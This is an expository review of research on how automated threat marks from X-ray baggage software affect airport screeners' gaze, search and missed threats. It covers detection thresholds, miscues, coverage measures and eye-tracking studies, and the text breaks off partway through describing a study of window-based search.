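# Eye tracking of airport baggage screeners who work with automated threat marks

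## The screening task and the automated marks

Airport security officers called screeners inspect X-ray images of cabin baggage to keep guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited articles off aircraft. At a growing number of checkpoints, automated threat recognition (ATR) software also searches these images and raises an alarm when part of an image resembles a threat. The alarm is usually a mark, a coloured frame around the suspicious area, and the screener then judges the marked image.

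A mark can help by drawing the screener's eyes to something they might have passed over. It could also do harm, because the software misses some threats. If the screener's eyes stay on the mark, they may spend less time looking at an unmarked threat (one the software did not mark, whether or not it marked something else) than they would have without the software. Researchers can study this with eye tracking. A camera records where on the image a person looks and for how long, and researchers can compare that record with the threats the person found and missed.

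### From the belt to the decision

A cabin bag moves through the X-ray machine on a belt, and an image of its contents appears on the screener's monitor. Older machines show a single flat view. The Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA) in Zurich describes two later generations. Multi-view machines show the bag from two viewpoints, and computed tomography (CT) machines produce a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate.

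The colours on the screen are artificial. The machine measures X-rays at a high and a low energy and uses the two readings to estimate the effective atomic number of whatever is in the beam, which is a clue to the material. On the scanner used in *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (Liang, Sigman and colleagues, 2019), metal appears blue, organic material orange, and anything in between green. Because X-rays pass through the whole bag, objects overlap in a flat view, and much of the screener's skill lies in telling them apart.

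Many airports limit screeners to 15 seconds per image, according to Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. In the simulator they used, the screener clicks "OK" for a harmless bag and "NOT OK" for a suspect one. A "NOT OK" answer counts only once the screener has clicked on the suspicious object. At an airport, a suspect bag goes on to secondary search, where another screener tests it for traces of explosives or opens it by hand. European rules require a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening.

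A wrong "OK" lets a threat through, while a wrong "NOT OK" takes a few minutes of somebody's time. But nearly all bags are harmless, so even a modest rate of wrong "NOT OK" answers fills the secondary search area and slows the lane.

When the machine marks suspected explosives, the airport must also decide who resolves the alarm. Under on-screen alarm resolution, the screener inspects the image and decides whether the alarm is correct. Under an automated decision, every bag with an alarm goes straight to secondary search. Most of the research on marks assumes on-screen resolution, because the screener can overrule the machine only under that procedure.

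### Rare threats and projected ones

Very few passengers pack a weapon, and almost none pack a bomb. Liang and colleagues cite a count of 4,239 firearms found in carry-on bags in the United States in 2018, or about a dozen a day across all the country's checkpoints. A screener may well work for years without seeing a real bomb.

The rarity of threats makes screening harder in two ways. People who rarely see a target become more inclined to answer that there is none, so they miss more of the targets that do appear. Screeners also seldom find out when they have wrongly cleared a bag. The industry addresses both problems with threat image projection, which merges a pre-recorded X-ray image of a threat into the image of a real passenger's bag and logs whether the screener reports it. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022)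 estimate that projection and covert tests, in which testers send simulated threats through the checkpoint, together raise prevalence (the share of images that contain a threat) to about 2–4%.

Airports also use projection to test screeners. A screener's hit rate here is the share of projected threats that the screener reports. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a required minimum must retrain and pass an examination before returning to the monitor. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport.

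It is less clear how well that number applies to real threats. The same researchers had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from the airport's single-view machines, without ATR marks or gaze recording. After correcting for how they had drawn the sample, they found that 24% of the images showed an artefact, such as a threat that seemed to penetrate another object, and 26% showed an unrealistic scenario; 34% had at least one of the two faults. When the system had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, 65% of the images had a fault, compared with 8% when it had projected the threat into a bag. A screener who learns to spot the artefact can score a hit without searching for a threat, so 88% is probably an overestimate, by an unknown amount.

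Experimenters use much the same method. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues built their test images by merging recorded threats into X-ray images of real passenger bags. Former screeners chose the bags and the threats, and the images did not come from the airport's projection system.

### How the software places a mark

Two kinds of ATR matter at the checkpoint. Explosives detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB) estimate material properties, such as density and effective atomic number, for each region of the image and raise an alarm where the values fit an explosive. Automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS) use shape to look for guns, knives and similar objects. Bahic's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, a trade article based on interviews with manufacturers, makes the same distinction, although Nuctech, one of the manufacturers quoted, feeds both shape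 and material properties into its models. The distinction is becoming less clear, but the meaning of a mark still depends on which kind of system produced it, so a frame from an EDSCB indicates a possible explosive and gives no information about knives.

Shape recognition is the younger of the two. Akcay and Breckon (2020), in *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*, divide its history into conventional machine learning, in which engineers chose the visual features for the software to measure, and deep learning, in which a neural network learns the features from labelled examples. Liang and colleagues' prototype, funded by the US Transportation Security Administration, needed roughly 3,400 to 3,500 images for each of four threat classes (firearms, sharp objects, blunt objects and liquids), and the team spent more than 400 working hours packing, scanning and labelling.

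Their more accurate models make a mark in two passes. The network first lays a grid of reference boxes of many sizes over the whole image and scores each one on how likely it is to contain an object of interest. The highest-scoring boxes go to a second stage, which assigns each to a class, adjusts its edges to fit the object, and produces a final score. The software then removes duplicate boxes around the same object and compares each remaining score with a threshold. Only boxes above the threshold appear on the screen, so the screener doesn't know where the software found weaker candidates.

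Somebody has to choose that threshold, and any setting will miss some threats, mark some harmless bags, or both. Suppose ten bags pass through, four with a threat and six without, which is an invented example with a far higher share of threats than any airport sees. The highest-scoring region in each of the four threat bags is the threat itself, with scores of 0.91, 0.78, 0.55 and 0.34. In the six harmless bags, the highest scores are 0.62, 0.47, 0.38, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.08.

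| Threshold | Threats marked (of 4) | Threats left unmarked | Harmless bags marked (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.30 catches both of the missed threats but also puts a frame on half of the harmless bags. No threshold separates all the threats from all the harmless bags, because one harmless bag scores higher than two of the threats. Better software would move the scores further apart, which changing the threshold cannot do. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues note that designers usually prefer a liberal setting, which catches more threats but produces more false alarms.

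### What a mark can get right and wrong

CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) found in a survey of suppliers that most commercial APIDS draw a coloured box around the object. Some add a sound, a label for the type of threat or a confidence score, and some can shade the object itself in CT images. One product also puts a red border around the screen and displays the word "Alert".

That red border is a whole-image cue, which signals that the bag may hold a threat but doesn't show where. Research papers often call it an indirect cue and call the mark a direct cue. After a whole-image cue, the screener knows that the search is more likely to find something but still has to do all of it. A mark also gives a location, so it can shorten the search or, at worst, replace it. Because the two cues affect eye movements so differently, experiments with one are weak evidence about the other.

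For a single image with at most one threat and at most one mark, there are five possible outcomes.

| | Mark on the threat | Mark on a harmless area | No mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image contains a threat** | Correct mark | Miscue | Unmarked threat, no alarm |
| **Image contains no threat** | (impossible) | Automation false alarm | Correctly no alarm |

In a miscue, the machine frames a harmless object in a bag and leaves a real threat in the same bag unmarked. A crude tally by bag might score this as a success, because the bag does contain a threat. But a screener who checks the frame, finds a harmless object and clears the bag has resolved the alarm correctly and still missed the threat.

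Miscues follow from the design of EDSCB. The system looks only for explosives, so it leaves a knife unmarked even when it works perfectly, and any false alarm on the same bag becomes a miscue. If ordinary contents set off the software about as often in bags with a knife as in bags without one, the share of knife bags with a miscue will be close to the system's ordinary false alarm rate. Real images can also be more complicated than the table, because a detector displays every box above its threshold, so one image may carry both a correct mark and a wrong one. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues excluded this case by allowing no more than one alarm per image.

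### Published performance of the machines

The usually cited figures for explosives detection with multi-view machines are hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20%, from *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018). Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues still quoted them in 2025, but expected CT-based systems to reach a hit rate of 80% or more with a false alarm rate of 5% or less.

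With a false alarm rate of 10%, almost all marks are wrong, because so few bags contain a bomb. Suppose that ten of 10,000 bags contain one, which is far more than in reality, and that the machine has a hit rate of 80%. It marks eight of the bombs and misses two, but it also marks 999 of the 9,990 harmless bags. Only eight of the 1,007 marked bags therefore contain a bomb. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the screener would see about 500 wrong marks instead of 999, and still only about one mark in 63 would be right.

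Screeners who work with such a machine therefore reasonably learn from experience that marks are usually wrong and that unmarked bags are almost always harmless. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger distinguish two resulting behaviours, compliance and reliance. Compliance is the share of automation alarms after which the screener also reports a threat, and it tends to fall when most alarms prove false. Reliance is the share of images without an alarm on which the screener reports no threat. A screener with high reliance is nearly always right about unmarked bags, but can miss a bomb that the machine failed to mark.

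The published numbers for guns and knives are less reliable. The 2023 CASRA survey covered ten suppliers of APIDS. Those who answered the question reported detection rates above 80%, and often above 90%, for almost all categories of item. They reported false alarm rates from almost zero to 10%, with an average below 5%. These figures come from the suppliers themselves, and each firm used its own test items. CASRA treats the detection rates as a rough estimate that does not allow comparison between products. The public version of the survey gives numerical detection rates for only two named firms out of the ten, and one of those rates dates from an earlier round in 2021.

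Liang and colleagues measured their prototype on images held back from training. The best of their four models reached a mean average precision of 0.94 out of 1. Mean average precision is the area under a curve that plots, across all thresholds, the share of drawn boxes that are correct against the share of threats that receive a correct box, averaged over the four classes of threat. It is a good way to compare models, but it is not a hit rate, and an airport cannot tell from it how many threats would go unmarked at the threshold it actually uses. The team also packed the test bags themselves, and nearly all of the bags held a threat.

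In 2019 airports were still testing automated gun and knife detection (Chavaillaz et al., 2019). By January 2026 Frankfurt Airport was putting APIDS on more than 50 CT scanners, with staff keeping the final decision (Bielby, 2026, *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints*). In April 2026 one such system gained European certification for use in lanes where screeners see only the images with an alarm (Bielby, 2026, *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*). No independently measured hit or false alarm rates appear to be available for the systems of 2025 and 2026. Any estimate of how many threats go unmarked at checkpoints today is therefore shaky, because it has to rely on older figures and the machines have probably improved.

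### Who has been studied, and with what

An experiment on how automated marks affect a screener's search would ideally combine professional screeners, realistic bag images with marks on them, and a record of gaze. Few studies have all three, though most have some of them, and what is missing differs from study to study.

Realism is a strength of the studies with professional screeners. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues analysed data from 99 certified screeners at one international airport, each of whom judged 534 colour images in two views. Red frames imitated an EDSCB with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%, close to the real machines of the time. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger analysed data from 98 screeners who judged images of electronic devices, some in trays and some inside bags. Two of the three groups saw marks from a simulated system with a hit rate of 75% and a false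 alarm rate of 9%, and the third saw none. Neither team recorded gaze, so both have to infer where the screeners looked from which threats they reported and how long they took to answer.

Other studies differ from airport screening in their participants or images. In a 2005 experiment, Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan used direct cues on baggage images, but their participants were students who searched for knives in greyscale pictures. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues cite only detection results from this experiment. For the claim that people mainly inspect the marked areas, they cite a 2012 eye-tracking study by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, which comes from research on medical screening and used no baggage images.

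Even the realistic experiments include threats and miscues more often than screeners would meet them at a checkpoint. In the 2025 study, 24% of the images contained a threat, compared with the 2–4% that projection and covert tests produce at work. Half of all images with a gun or a knife carried a miscue in one group, and a quarter did in another, whereas a false alarm rate of 6–20% would suggest a share within that range. The researchers needed these higher rates to have enough trials for their statistics, and they expect miscues to do more harm when threats are rarer. They may be right, but screeners who see miscues often can also learn to ignore them, which would make the laboratory effect too small. We cannot tell from the experiment how these two influences combine at an airport.

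Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues propose eye tracking as one of the next steps, to find out whether a miscue cuts short the scanning of the rest of the bag or interferes with detection in some other way. Hit rates alone cannot show which happens, because a screener will click "OK" whether they never looked at a knife or looked straight at it and mistook it for something else.

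## What gaze records show about search and missed threats

A screener who has missed a knife usually cannot say whether they looked at it. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought their eyes had paused. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. Researchers therefore need to record eye movements, and they must make several choices to turn the recording into a measurement, some of which can change the conclusion.

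### From eye positions to time on a threat

McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, used an eye tracker that sampled gaze position 250 times a second.

Software then sorts the samples into fixations and saccades. A fixation is a brief pause on one spot, when the person takes in detail. A saccade is the fast jump to the next spot, when the person sees very little. McCarley and colleagues counted a movement as a saccade if it was longer than 0.2° and either reached a speed of 30° per second or accelerated at 9,500° per second squared or more. The degrees are angles at the eye, and 1° is about one centimetre on a screen 57 centimetres away.

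In *Is that a gun?*, which reports an experiment at Loughborough University in England, Liu, Gale and colleagues grouped gaze samples by position instead. They counted samples that stayed within a radius of 2.5° for a minimum time as one fixation. This coarser rule merges neighbouring pauses that McCarley and colleagues would have counted separately, so the numbers of fixations in the two studies are not comparable.

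Next, the researchers draw a region of interest around the threat. McCarley and colleagues counted a fixation as on the knife if it fell inside or within 2° of the smallest rectangle that fits around the knife. The Loughborough team followed the outline of the object and added about 1°, partly because their tracker could be wrong by 0.5° to 0.7°. Dwell time is the total time that the eyes rest inside the region. CASRA's *June 2025 experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) announces a comparison of screeners' gaze with and without APIDS. Dwell time is among its measures, but the announcement reports no findings yet.

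A 2° margin greatly enlarges the region counted as a small object. The smallest knives in McCarley's experiment measured about 2.7° by 0.6°. If such a knife lies level, its rectangle has an area of 1.6 square degrees, and the margin increases that to about 27. The smallest bags measured about 10° by 8°, so the region around the knife could take up about a third of the bag. Some fixations counted as "on the knife" must have been on whatever lay next to it.

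*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews about fifteen years of this research. Once the regions are defined, researchers measure how well people's eyes find a threat by the share of threats they fixate, the time until they first fixate one, and the number of harmless objects they fixate before it. Researchers measure how well people recognise a threat by the time from the first fixation on it to the answer, and by the share of fixated threats that people report.

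### How much of the image counts as searched

Coverage is the share of the image that falls within a set distance of at least one fixation. Researchers base that distance on the useful field of view, the region around a fixation within which the searcher can detect the target, and they often take the size of that region from earlier work.

A square image 16.5° on a side, slightly larger than the largest bags in McCarley's experiment, has an area of about 272 square degrees. With a circular field 2.1° across, one fixation covers about 3.5 square degrees (π × 1.05²), or 1.3% of the image. With a field 5° across, one fixation covers about 19.6 square degrees (π × 2.5²), or 7.2%. The wider field has 2.4 times the diameter but 5.7 times the area.

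Adding up these percentages works only if the circles do not overlap. The table below shows four invented searches of the same image. In two, a person makes nine fixations in a three-by-three grid, with neighbouring fixations either 2.5° or 5.5° apart. In the other two, the fixations land at random. If we ignore the edges of the image, the expected coverage of random fixations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of the image that one fixation covers and *n* is the number of fixations.

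| Invented search | Coverage with a 2.1° field | Coverage with a 5° field |
|---|---|---|
| 9 fixations, 2.5° apart | 11% | 34% |
| 9 fixations, 5.5° apart | 11% | 65% |
| 40 random fixations | 40% | 95% |
| 60 random fixations | 54% | 99% |

Suppose one group of screeners keeps its fixations close together and another spreads them out. A researcher who assumes that each fixation covers a 2.1° field will find no difference in coverage between the groups, while one who assumes 5° will find that the spread-out group covered almost twice as much. When fixations are random, the larger field instead makes differences smaller. Going from 40 to 60 fixations adds about 14 percentage points of coverage with the 2.1° field but only four with the 5° field, because 40 fixations already cover nearly all of the image. Variation between people could easily hide a four-point difference.

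Published estimates of the field differ enough to matter. Wu and Wolfe cite a lung study by Kundel and colleagues that put the most effective field at a radius of 3.5°, or 7° across. A field that size would cover 14% of the example image in one fixation. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* uses 2.5° for CT scans, half the usual value for flat medical images. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reviews research on reading lung images and gives 5° for chest X-rays and 2.7° for CT. The field also depends on the target and the clutter around it, so a single value for all the threats in a bag is a simplification.

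Wu and Wolfe advise caution with any claim about how much of an image somebody examined. They are more confident in comparisons between two conditions, unless the useful field differs between them. That seems right but incomplete, because in the table the useful field is the same for both searches, and whether their coverage differs still depends on the size assumed. Anyone testing whether marks reduce coverage would do well to repeat the calculation with several field sizes.

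Examining more of an image is not always better. Wu and Wolfe report that radiologists who read lung CT scans searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, yet this part contained 75% of the nodules. Experts learn which areas they can skip. Screeners have much less to guide them, because passengers pack in no fixed order. Colour helps to some extent, but screeners look for explosives and metal weapons at the same time, and these appear in different colours. Donnelly and colleagues found that people who search for two colours at once fixate more objects that have neither. Skipping part of a bag is therefore probably riskier than skipping part of a lung.

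CT images of bags make gaze even harder to measure. When a screener can rotate the image or move through it in slices, a point on the screen no longer corresponds to one place in the bag, so the software has to log what was on display at each moment. In 2019, Donnelly and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how CT would affect screeners' eye movements.

### Search errors and recognition errors

A miss is a search error if the person never fixated the threat, and a recognition error if they fixated it but did not judge it to be a threat. The distinction comes from research on chest X-rays by Kundel and colleagues, who also divided the misses after a fixation by how long the X-ray reader had looked. They assumed that readers who fixated briefly had noticed nothing of interest, and that those who fixated long or repeatedly had noticed something but made the wrong decision about it. Wu and Wolfe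 recount that in one lung study, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% followed a brief fixation and 45% followed a long one. McCarley and colleagues treat all misses after a fixation as recognition errors.

People often look straight at a target and miss it. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last case. Twenty radiologists failed to notice it, although they looked at it for about a third of a second on average. They were attending to small, round, white shapes, and the gorilla had none of those features.

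Screeners expect knives, so the gorilla is an extreme case. In *Is that a gun?*, which is closer to the airport task, ten novices searched 50 bag images, half of them harmless, with no time limit and no automated marks. Their eyes rested for an average of 5.8 seconds on the threats they reported and 5.9 seconds on the threats they missed. After looking for that long, they surely noticed the missed threats but did not recognize them. A researcher could not have told the hits from the misses by dwell time alone.

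Classifying a miss as a search error is also uncertain. People can detect a target in their peripheral vision, so they may also notice a threat without looking directly at it and dismiss it. The miss would then count as a search error, although the person had considered the object. Widening the margin of the region around the threat also turns some search errors into recognition errors, even though the person's behavior is the same.

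### What practice changed

McCarley and colleagues give detailed figures for baggage search without marks. Sixteen young adults, none described in the paper as a screener, looked for knives in colour X-ray images supplied by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Each person completed five sessions and received feedback after every answer. Each session had 300 images, 60 of which contained a knife. The first four sessions used the same set of four knives. The fifth used four different knives to test whether the benefit of practice carried over.

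The next table converts the published averages into outcomes per 100 knives. The totals can differ by a point from the paper's hit rates (71% in session 1, 80% in session 4 and 76% in session 5) because of rounding.

| Outcome per 100 knives | Session 1 | Session 4 | Session 5 (new knives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixated and reported | 53 | 59 | 59 |
| Fixated but missed (recognition error) | 16 | 7 | 10 |
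| Not fixated but reported | 17 | 21 | 17 |
| Not fixated and missed (search error) | 14 | 13 | 14 |

Practice more than halved recognition errors but barely changed search errors. Some recognition errors returned when the knives were unfamiliar. McCarley and colleagues acknowledge that this was probably a mild test of unfamiliarity, because the new threats were still knives and participants knew they would look different.

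The participants also reported more than half of the knives they had never fixated. They must have recognised many of these while looking more than 2° away from them, because they wrongly reported a knife in only about 5% of the harmless bags, which is too few for guessing to explain the result.

Scanning became faster with practice. People needed 2.8 saccades to reach the knife in the first session and 2.0 in the fourth, and the time to clear a harmless bag fell from 3.9 to 2.1 seconds. McCarley and colleagues suspect that people simply became less meticulous and rechecked fewer places. They might also have fixated more knives after practice if they had kept searching for as long as before. Their instructions were to take no more time than necessary, so they may have used all of the improvement to finish sooner.

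McCarley and colleagues conclude that training should aim at recognition, with threats as varied as possible, and should not try to teach scanning. The drop in session 5 supports using varied threats. The advice on scanning has weaker support, because they did not try to teach scanning in this experiment. They rely instead on earlier research, including work on chest X-rays, in which people found it hard to adopt a scanning strategy.

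Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, tested whether people search more accurately when shown where they have looked, so that they can return to places they skipped. In six experiments, 109 people searched for a faint shape, mostly in outdoor scenes. The feedback shaded the areas a person had or had not looked at, or pointed out the least viewed areas after the first answer. Accuracy improved in only one experiment, and the improvement disappeared when Drew and Williams repeated that experiment with more frequent targets. They regard the improvement as a false positive.

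Feedback aimed at recognition errors has had mixed results. Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists did better after seeing which spots they had looked at for a long time without reporting anything. Liu (2008), in *Improving the performance of airport luggage inspection*, similarly circled every area of a bag image where the eyes had rested for more than a second, but found no significant improvement. These circles look much like automated marks, but they add no new information about the bag and only direct people back to objects they have already judged.

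### Professional screeners in the laboratory and at work

Novices who have practised for four sessions are still much less skilled than professional screeners. In *Detection of terrorist threats in air passenger luggage*, Liu, Gale and Song (2007) recorded the gaze of screeners and novices as they searched 30 images for guns, knives and improvised explosive devices, without automated marks. The screeners fixated the threats sooner and were significantly more likely to report a threat once they had fixated it. At the very start of the search, both groups looked at places with similar visual properties, so the screeners' advantage must have come later.

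Both groups missed most of the explosive devices, mainly because they misinterpreted them. The ten novices in *Is that a gun?* had the same difficulty. Their eyes reached explosive devices after 0.8 seconds on average and stayed there for 7.1 seconds, compared with 1.7 and 3.9 seconds for guns and knives. A home-made bomb has no standard outline that a person could know from films or daily life.

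If people already look at explosive devices and fail to recognise them, a mark from an EDSCB can't help much by drawing their eyes to the device, but it can still help by identifying the object as suspicious. The finding needs some caution because 30 images cannot have included many explosive devices. It is also almost twenty years old, and today's screeners may well do better, since Donnelly and colleagues report that training improves the detection of explosive devices more than that of guns and knives.

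Another reason the laboratory figures probably understate both kinds of error is that threats were much more common in McCarley's experiment than they are at a checkpoint. Donnelly and colleagues found that when targets are rare, people fixate fewer objects before they stop, reach the target later, and are less likely to recognise it when they do. Overlap between objects also increases both kinds of error, but Donnelly and colleagues reduced this problem in their own experiments by showing objects at different depths. CT images might offer screeners some of the same benefit.

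Almost all of this evidence comes from people who sat alone in front of a test screen. In *Visual inspection problem-solving strategies at different experience levels*, Swann, Popovic and Wiredja (2024) instead studied screeners at work. They recorded video and eye-tracking data from 39 professional screeners at an Australian international airport, according to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2024). The screeners fell into four groups, from beginners to experts. The research question was how screeners solve problems, and it did not involve automated marks.

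Besides looking at the image and deciding, screeners changed its appearance with the machine's functions and asked colleagues whether an object was a threat. Experienced screeners more often decided without doing either. Less experienced screeners tended to pass the decision to somebody else or keep searching, which QUT describes as slow and weak. Beginners needed about six months on the job to match experienced screeners at problem solving, and the results suggest that this skill takes longer to develop than visual search.

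Dwell time is harder to interpret at a checkpoint than in the laboratory. In the laboratory, a long dwell on a missed threat usually means that the person could not identify it. At a checkpoint, the screener may be trying another image setting or waiting for a colleague's answer. Field recordings also cannot easily separate search errors from recognition errors, because nobody knows which cleared bags contained a threat unless the system projected the threat into the image.

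### Gaze as a check on the screener's alarm

Gaze could be used to check hits as well as misses. Kierzkowski, Kisiel and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Use of Eye-Tracking in Marking Prohibited Items*, point out that a screener raises the alarm by pressing a button on the X-ray machine, without indicating an object. If the system has projected a gun into the bag and the screener presses the button because of a harmless bottle, the system still records a hit.

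To find out how often this happens, Kierzkowski and colleagues gave 100 images from a real projection system to ten operators who were completing their training. Thirty of the images contained a threat, and the operators had to mark the prohibited items themselves. Under the usual scoring, the operators had 255 hits out of a possible 300. In 20 of those cases the operator had meant a different object, so the average hit rate falls from 85% to 78%. The overstatement ranged from zero, for an operator who had found all 28 of the threats recorded as hits, to 13 points, for one who had 29 recorded hits but had found only 25 of the threats.

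Ten trainees are too few for a good estimate of the error among experienced screeners, but the problem could grow with automated marks. A screener who presses the button because a mark framed a harmless object would get credit for a threat elsewhere in the bag that they never identified.

Kierzkowski and colleagues measured the size of the error from the operators' own marks, so this part of the study does not show how well gaze would correct it. They tested the eye tracker separately on 30 people who were not certified screeners, each of whom looked at 170 points on a pair of 19-inch monitors. The tracker's average error at a point ranged from 41 to 106 pixels, or roughly 1 to 2.5 centimetres, and the largest single error was 175 pixels, a little over 4 centimetres. The team had hoped to stay within 50 pixels at least 95% of the time, but fewer than one point in ten had an average error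 that small.

With errors of this size, the system could reject a correct alarm because the recorded gaze fell just outside a small object. Using a larger region around the object would prevent some of these mistakes, but the system would also accept more alarms from people who were looking at something next to the threat. Kierzkowski and colleagues acknowledge that gaze data can remove only part of the scoring error.

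Better trackers would not solve the whole problem, because people can recognise a threat without fixating it. In McCarley's fourth session, about 21 of every 80 reported knives had no fixation within 2°, so a rule that required one would have rejected about a quarter of the hits. Trained operators may look at an object more carefully before they stop a bag, which would reduce that loss. But where the machine allows it, having operators click on the suspicious object, as in the simulator that Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues used, is a simpler and more reliable check.

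## How marks change where people look

Apparently nobody has published gaze recordings of professional screeners working with marked bag images. The evidence on how marks change where people look comes instead from novices who searched bag images or looked for letters in visual noise, and from radiologists who read medical scans.

### A circle compared with a border

For a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*, Goh (2005) tracked the eyes of people who searched luggage images with one of two automated aids. One aid marked the suspected target with a green circle. The other gave a whole-image cue, a green border around the entire image. Each aid had a more reliable and a less reliable version. People used the aid in the first session and worked without it in the second, while a control group worked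 unaided in both. The participants were probably students, as they were in a related 2005 paper by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan.

Only the circle gives a location, so if the two aids are equally reliable, a difference in gaze between the groups should come from the location information. People with the circle spent more time inspecting the target than people with the border did.

People seem to have used the circle as a reason to examine the object more closely, which lengthened dwell time. Dwell time could easily have been shorter, since someone whose eyes go straight to the target might need only a glance before answering. It is harder to say whether the closer look helped people recognise the object, because the Loughborough novices looked at the threats they missed for just as long as at the threats they reported.

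In Goh's second session, which was unaided, people who had previously used an aid did better than people who had never had one, and those who had used the more reliable circle gained the most. This is contrary to the worry that people who rely on automation will do worse once it is gone. Goh suggests that the additional time they had spent looking at the targets may have made the targets easier to recognise later.

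This is plausible, because practice with knives in McCarley's experiment also improved recognition much more than search. But a reliable circle also shows people threats that they would otherwise miss and perhaps never learn about, so they could have learned more because they saw more threats. The circle may have caused both the longer dwell and the better second session, without one causing the other. Certified screeners have already trained on many threat images and have less left to learn, so the benefit seems more relevant to trainees.

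Greater reliability also improved performance more with the circle than with the border, where it made little difference. A likely reason is that after a correct border the person still has to find the threat, and may fail to. Goh also judged that people relied on the circle more appropriately than on the border.

The circle can cause what Goh calls attentional tunnelling, in which attention stays on the cued area at the expense of everything else. In the related paper, as Huegli and colleagues summarise it, students who searched for knives in greyscale bag images benefited from correct marks, particularly when the automation was reliable, but missed most of the knives when the mark was a miscue. It is unclear whether they ever looked at the knives they missed. The paper and the dissertation share an author, a year and a task, and may share participants, so it would be unwise to count them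 as independent evidence.

### Letters hidden in noise

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe studied gaze and misses together in 2012, in a much more artificial task. Forty-seven novices, divided between two experiments, searched for a letter T in visual noise. Some of them saw marks from a simulated computer-aided detection (CAD) system, the medical counterpart of ATR. The system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors, the shapes people were supposed to reject. In one experiment (the "location experiment"), the marks mainly helped people find where a target might be. In the other (the "identity experiment"), they mainly helped people decide whether a shape was the target.

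| | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| **Location experiment** | | |
| Hit rate, marked targets | 97% | 81% |
| Hit rate, unmarked targets | 56% | 81% |
| Coverage, smaller assumed field of view | 40.5% | 42.4% |
| Coverage, larger assumed field of view | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| **Identity experiment** | | |
| Coverage | 31.8% | 38.5% |

In the location experiment, people with marks missed 44% of the targets that the software had failed to mark, while people without marks missed 19% of the targets. People with marks missed almost none of the marked targets.

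An unmarked target in this experiment often came with a wrong mark elsewhere in the image. If the software marks each distractor 10% of the time, an image with five distractors has about a 41% chance of containing at least one wrong mark, and an image with ten has about a 65% chance. The 56% hit rate may therefore combine images with a wrong mark and images with no mark. Marking 10% of distractors is also not comparable to a 10% false alarm rate at an airport, because airports count false alarms per bag. A bag holds many objects, so a machine that marked a tenth of them would mark something in nearly every bag.

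The coverage figures also cast some doubt on the idea that people mainly inspect the marked areas, which Huegli and colleagues support by citing this research. If we assume the smaller field of view, people with marks still looked at about 40% of the image, almost as much as people without marks. They may well have looked at the marks first and for longer, but they cannot have looked only at the marks.

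### Less coverage without more misses

The drop in coverage is too small to explain the missed targets. In the location experiment, coverage with the smaller field fell from 42.4% to 40.5%. If a person's chance of finding an unmarked target were proportional to the share of the image they covered, the hit rate would have fallen from 81% to about 77%. With the larger field, it would hardly have changed. The actual hit rate was 56%.

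In the identity experiment, coverage fell by 6.7 percentage points, or about a sixth, but people did not miss significantly more unmarked targets. The other experiment found a clear loss on unmarked targets despite a smaller fall in coverage. The paper gives the hit rate for marked targets in the identity experiment as 83% in one place and 87% in another.

With only 47 people across both experiments, a moderate loss could have gone undetected in the one that showed no significant loss. A loss as large as the 25 points in the location experiment would probably have shown up, so the difference between the two results is likely to be real, though its exact size is uncertain.

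People can look at less of an image without missing more if the shapes are easy to notice but hard to tell apart. They can then see from some distance where all the candidates are, so the places they skip are mostly empty. When the shapes are hard to notice, even a small reduction in looking can remove the fixations that would have revealed a target. A person may also look near a target without taking it in because they are already fairly sure that the answer is elsewhere, and no measure of coverage would detect this.

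Bags present both kinds of difficulty. Searching for explosive devices resembles the identity experiment, since the Loughborough novices fixated the devices but often failed to recognise them. Searching for knives seems more like the location experiment, since practice hardly reduced the search errors of McCarley's participants. If the comparison holds, marks harm the detection of unmarked knives more than that of unmarked bombs. But the experiments used letters in noise, and a bag contains recognisable objects that can guide a search in ways noise cannot.

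Researchers who plan eye-tracking experiments with screeners cannot use average coverage as a measure of detection. They need to know whether screeners fixated the unmarked threats and how often they reported them.

### Searching through a small window

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) analysed data from 45 novices who searched greyscale X-ray images of bags for a gun or a knife. The study used neither marks nor an eye tracker. Each person saw the full image for a fifth of a second before it turned grey, then moved a small rectangular window over it with the mouse to uncover one part at a time. Each part turned grey again when the window moved away.

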